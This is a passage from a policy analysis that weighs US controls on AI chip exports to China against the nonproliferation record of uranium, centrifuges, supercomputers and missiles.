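- **Yield.** Some of the chips on each silicon wafer do not work. If half of them failed, a factory would have to make eight chips to get four good ones.
- **Software.** Programs written for Nvidia's chips may need rewriting, and a job split among many weaker chips loses time as they exchange data.

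Huawei says its network designs, which will soon link up to 100,000 chips, can make up for weaker individual chips. An analyst at Morgan Stanley agrees that the effective gap is narrowing. Neither has shown that such a network can train a large model as cheaply as Nvidia's chips do. If it could, developers like DeepSeek would have less reason to keep training on Nvidia's chips.

### The six questions applied to chips

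The record applies best to the question of how much time denial gains, although the evidence comes more from supercomputers than from centrifuges. Letting China buy Nvidia's H200 but not its Blackwell chips follows the same approach as the rising limits on computer exports in the 1990s. In both cases, refusals also encouraged domestic alternatives, giving India a reason to build the PARAM supercomputer and helping Huawei win customers. Nobody can yet say how many years of China's lag the controls have caused, because Nvidia had a large lead before they began.

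It is unclear whether acceptance and trade would restrain a capable state in the case of chips. India accepted some inspections in return for uranium. China was short of advanced chips in 2026, yet it steered its companies away from the H200 when the United States offered it, which suggests that China values independence from American suppliers more than quick access to better chips. Trade in chips might still secure restraint under other terms, because the American conditions covered who used the chips and did not limit China's AI programme. But India's experience gives one reason to doubt this, because China could reserve its best chips for military work, just as India could reserve scarce uranium for its weapons reactor.

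North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not apply to chips as a precedent, because there is no chip treaty for China to leave. The harsh sanctions on North Korea came through the UN Security Council, where China could veto similar measures against itself. That would leave only the penalties that the United States and its allies impose under their own laws, and CoCom's history suggests that the allies would argue over them.

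It is also unclear whether an inspected agreement could hold. Iran kept to the JCPOA's main limits for several years even though it could make its own centrifuges. Inspectors would probably find a data centre that uses gigawatts of power much more easily than a hidden centrifuge hall. But they could not learn what the chips were calculating by counting them, and no government has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors check. The JCPOA also began to fail when its most powerful member left, and any chip agreement between the United States and China would have two members that powerful.

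The record on force mostly does not apply to AI chips. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear sites. Because China has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres or chip factories would risk nuclear war. Covert sabotage is less dangerous, and Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI project would be fairly easy to disrupt. Sabotage seems not to have slowed Iran for long. But Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want the threat of sabotage to act as a deterrent, and there is no good evidence yet from Iran on whether such threats work. The record on force would apply more closely to a small state that depends on imported chips.

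Missiles are the closest comparison to chips for judging whether a treaty matters. In 2026 the United States loosened and then tightened its chip rules without needing anyone's agreement, much as it had relaxed its missile rules to sell more drones. North Korea and Iran both faced refusals from suppliers but later sold missiles to others, and Huawei could do the same with chips. Most countries never acquired powerful missiles, though, and an advanced chip factory is far harder to build than a copy of a Scud. Controls without a treaty may therefore limit advanced chip production to a few countries, even if they cannot stop China from becoming one of them.
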